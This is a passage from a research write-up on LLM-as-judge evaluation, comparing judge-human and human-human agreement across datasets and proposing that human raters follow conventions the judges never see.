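| Long answers (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Chat replies (USR Topical-Chat) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
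| Chat replies (USR PersonaChat) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

All seven sets show a gap between the first two columns, which could come from a mistaken standard that the judges share or from noisy human labels. In four of the six sets with several raters, the judges matched the labels better than one rater matched the others. This comparison slightly favors the judges, because the labels used to score them average one more rating than those used to score the rater.

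Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, dealt with this by comparing individual judges with individual people. On whether answers in eight Indian languages were linguistically acceptable, the average correlation was 0.356 between two judges, 0.357 between two people and only 0.207 between a judge and a person. Noise in the human ratings can't explain that gap, because it affects the correlation between people even more. For task quality, which has verifiable requirements, the correlations were 0.530, 0.474 and 0.418, in the same order. Agreement among judges is thus a better guide to agreement with people when a criterion has requirements that can be verified.

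One explanation for the gap is that raters follow conventions the judges never see. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives several possible cases:

- The essay raters had trained on writing by English learners in grades 8 to 12. The judges had only descriptions such as "Some errors in grammar and usage" and scored much lower. Adding one level to every score raised the share that matched the labels exactly from between 13 and 30% to between 47 and 60%.
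- The same wording for "engaging" applied to two collections of chat replies. Judges scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels below people on one and at most 0.31 below on the other, perhaps because people compared each reply with others in its collection.
- One criterion asks whether a chat reply uses a given fact well. For 18 replies there was no fact to use. The human label was "met" every time, while Jev returned "not met" for 16.

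Looking for disagreement would probably miss such cases. Han and Kim used the same Topical-Chat data, and their judges agreed most on whether a reply uses the given knowledge, out of the 11 qualities they tested (an alpha of 0.785 on the development data).

The explanation is tentative because the researchers arrived at these conventions by looking through the judges' errors. The judges also read a reworded version of each rubric, so some of the conventions may be written in the raters' own instructions. Shared training data or a general reluctance to give top marks could have similar effects. The results of a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, are harder to explain this way. It received the same essay descriptions as the other judges, yet it matched the labels exactly 51.0% of the time, against 51.4% for the raters. Giving the descriptions to untrained people could test the explanation.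 If they also scored the essays too low, the cause would be missing information that raters learn in training, rather than something peculiar to the judges.
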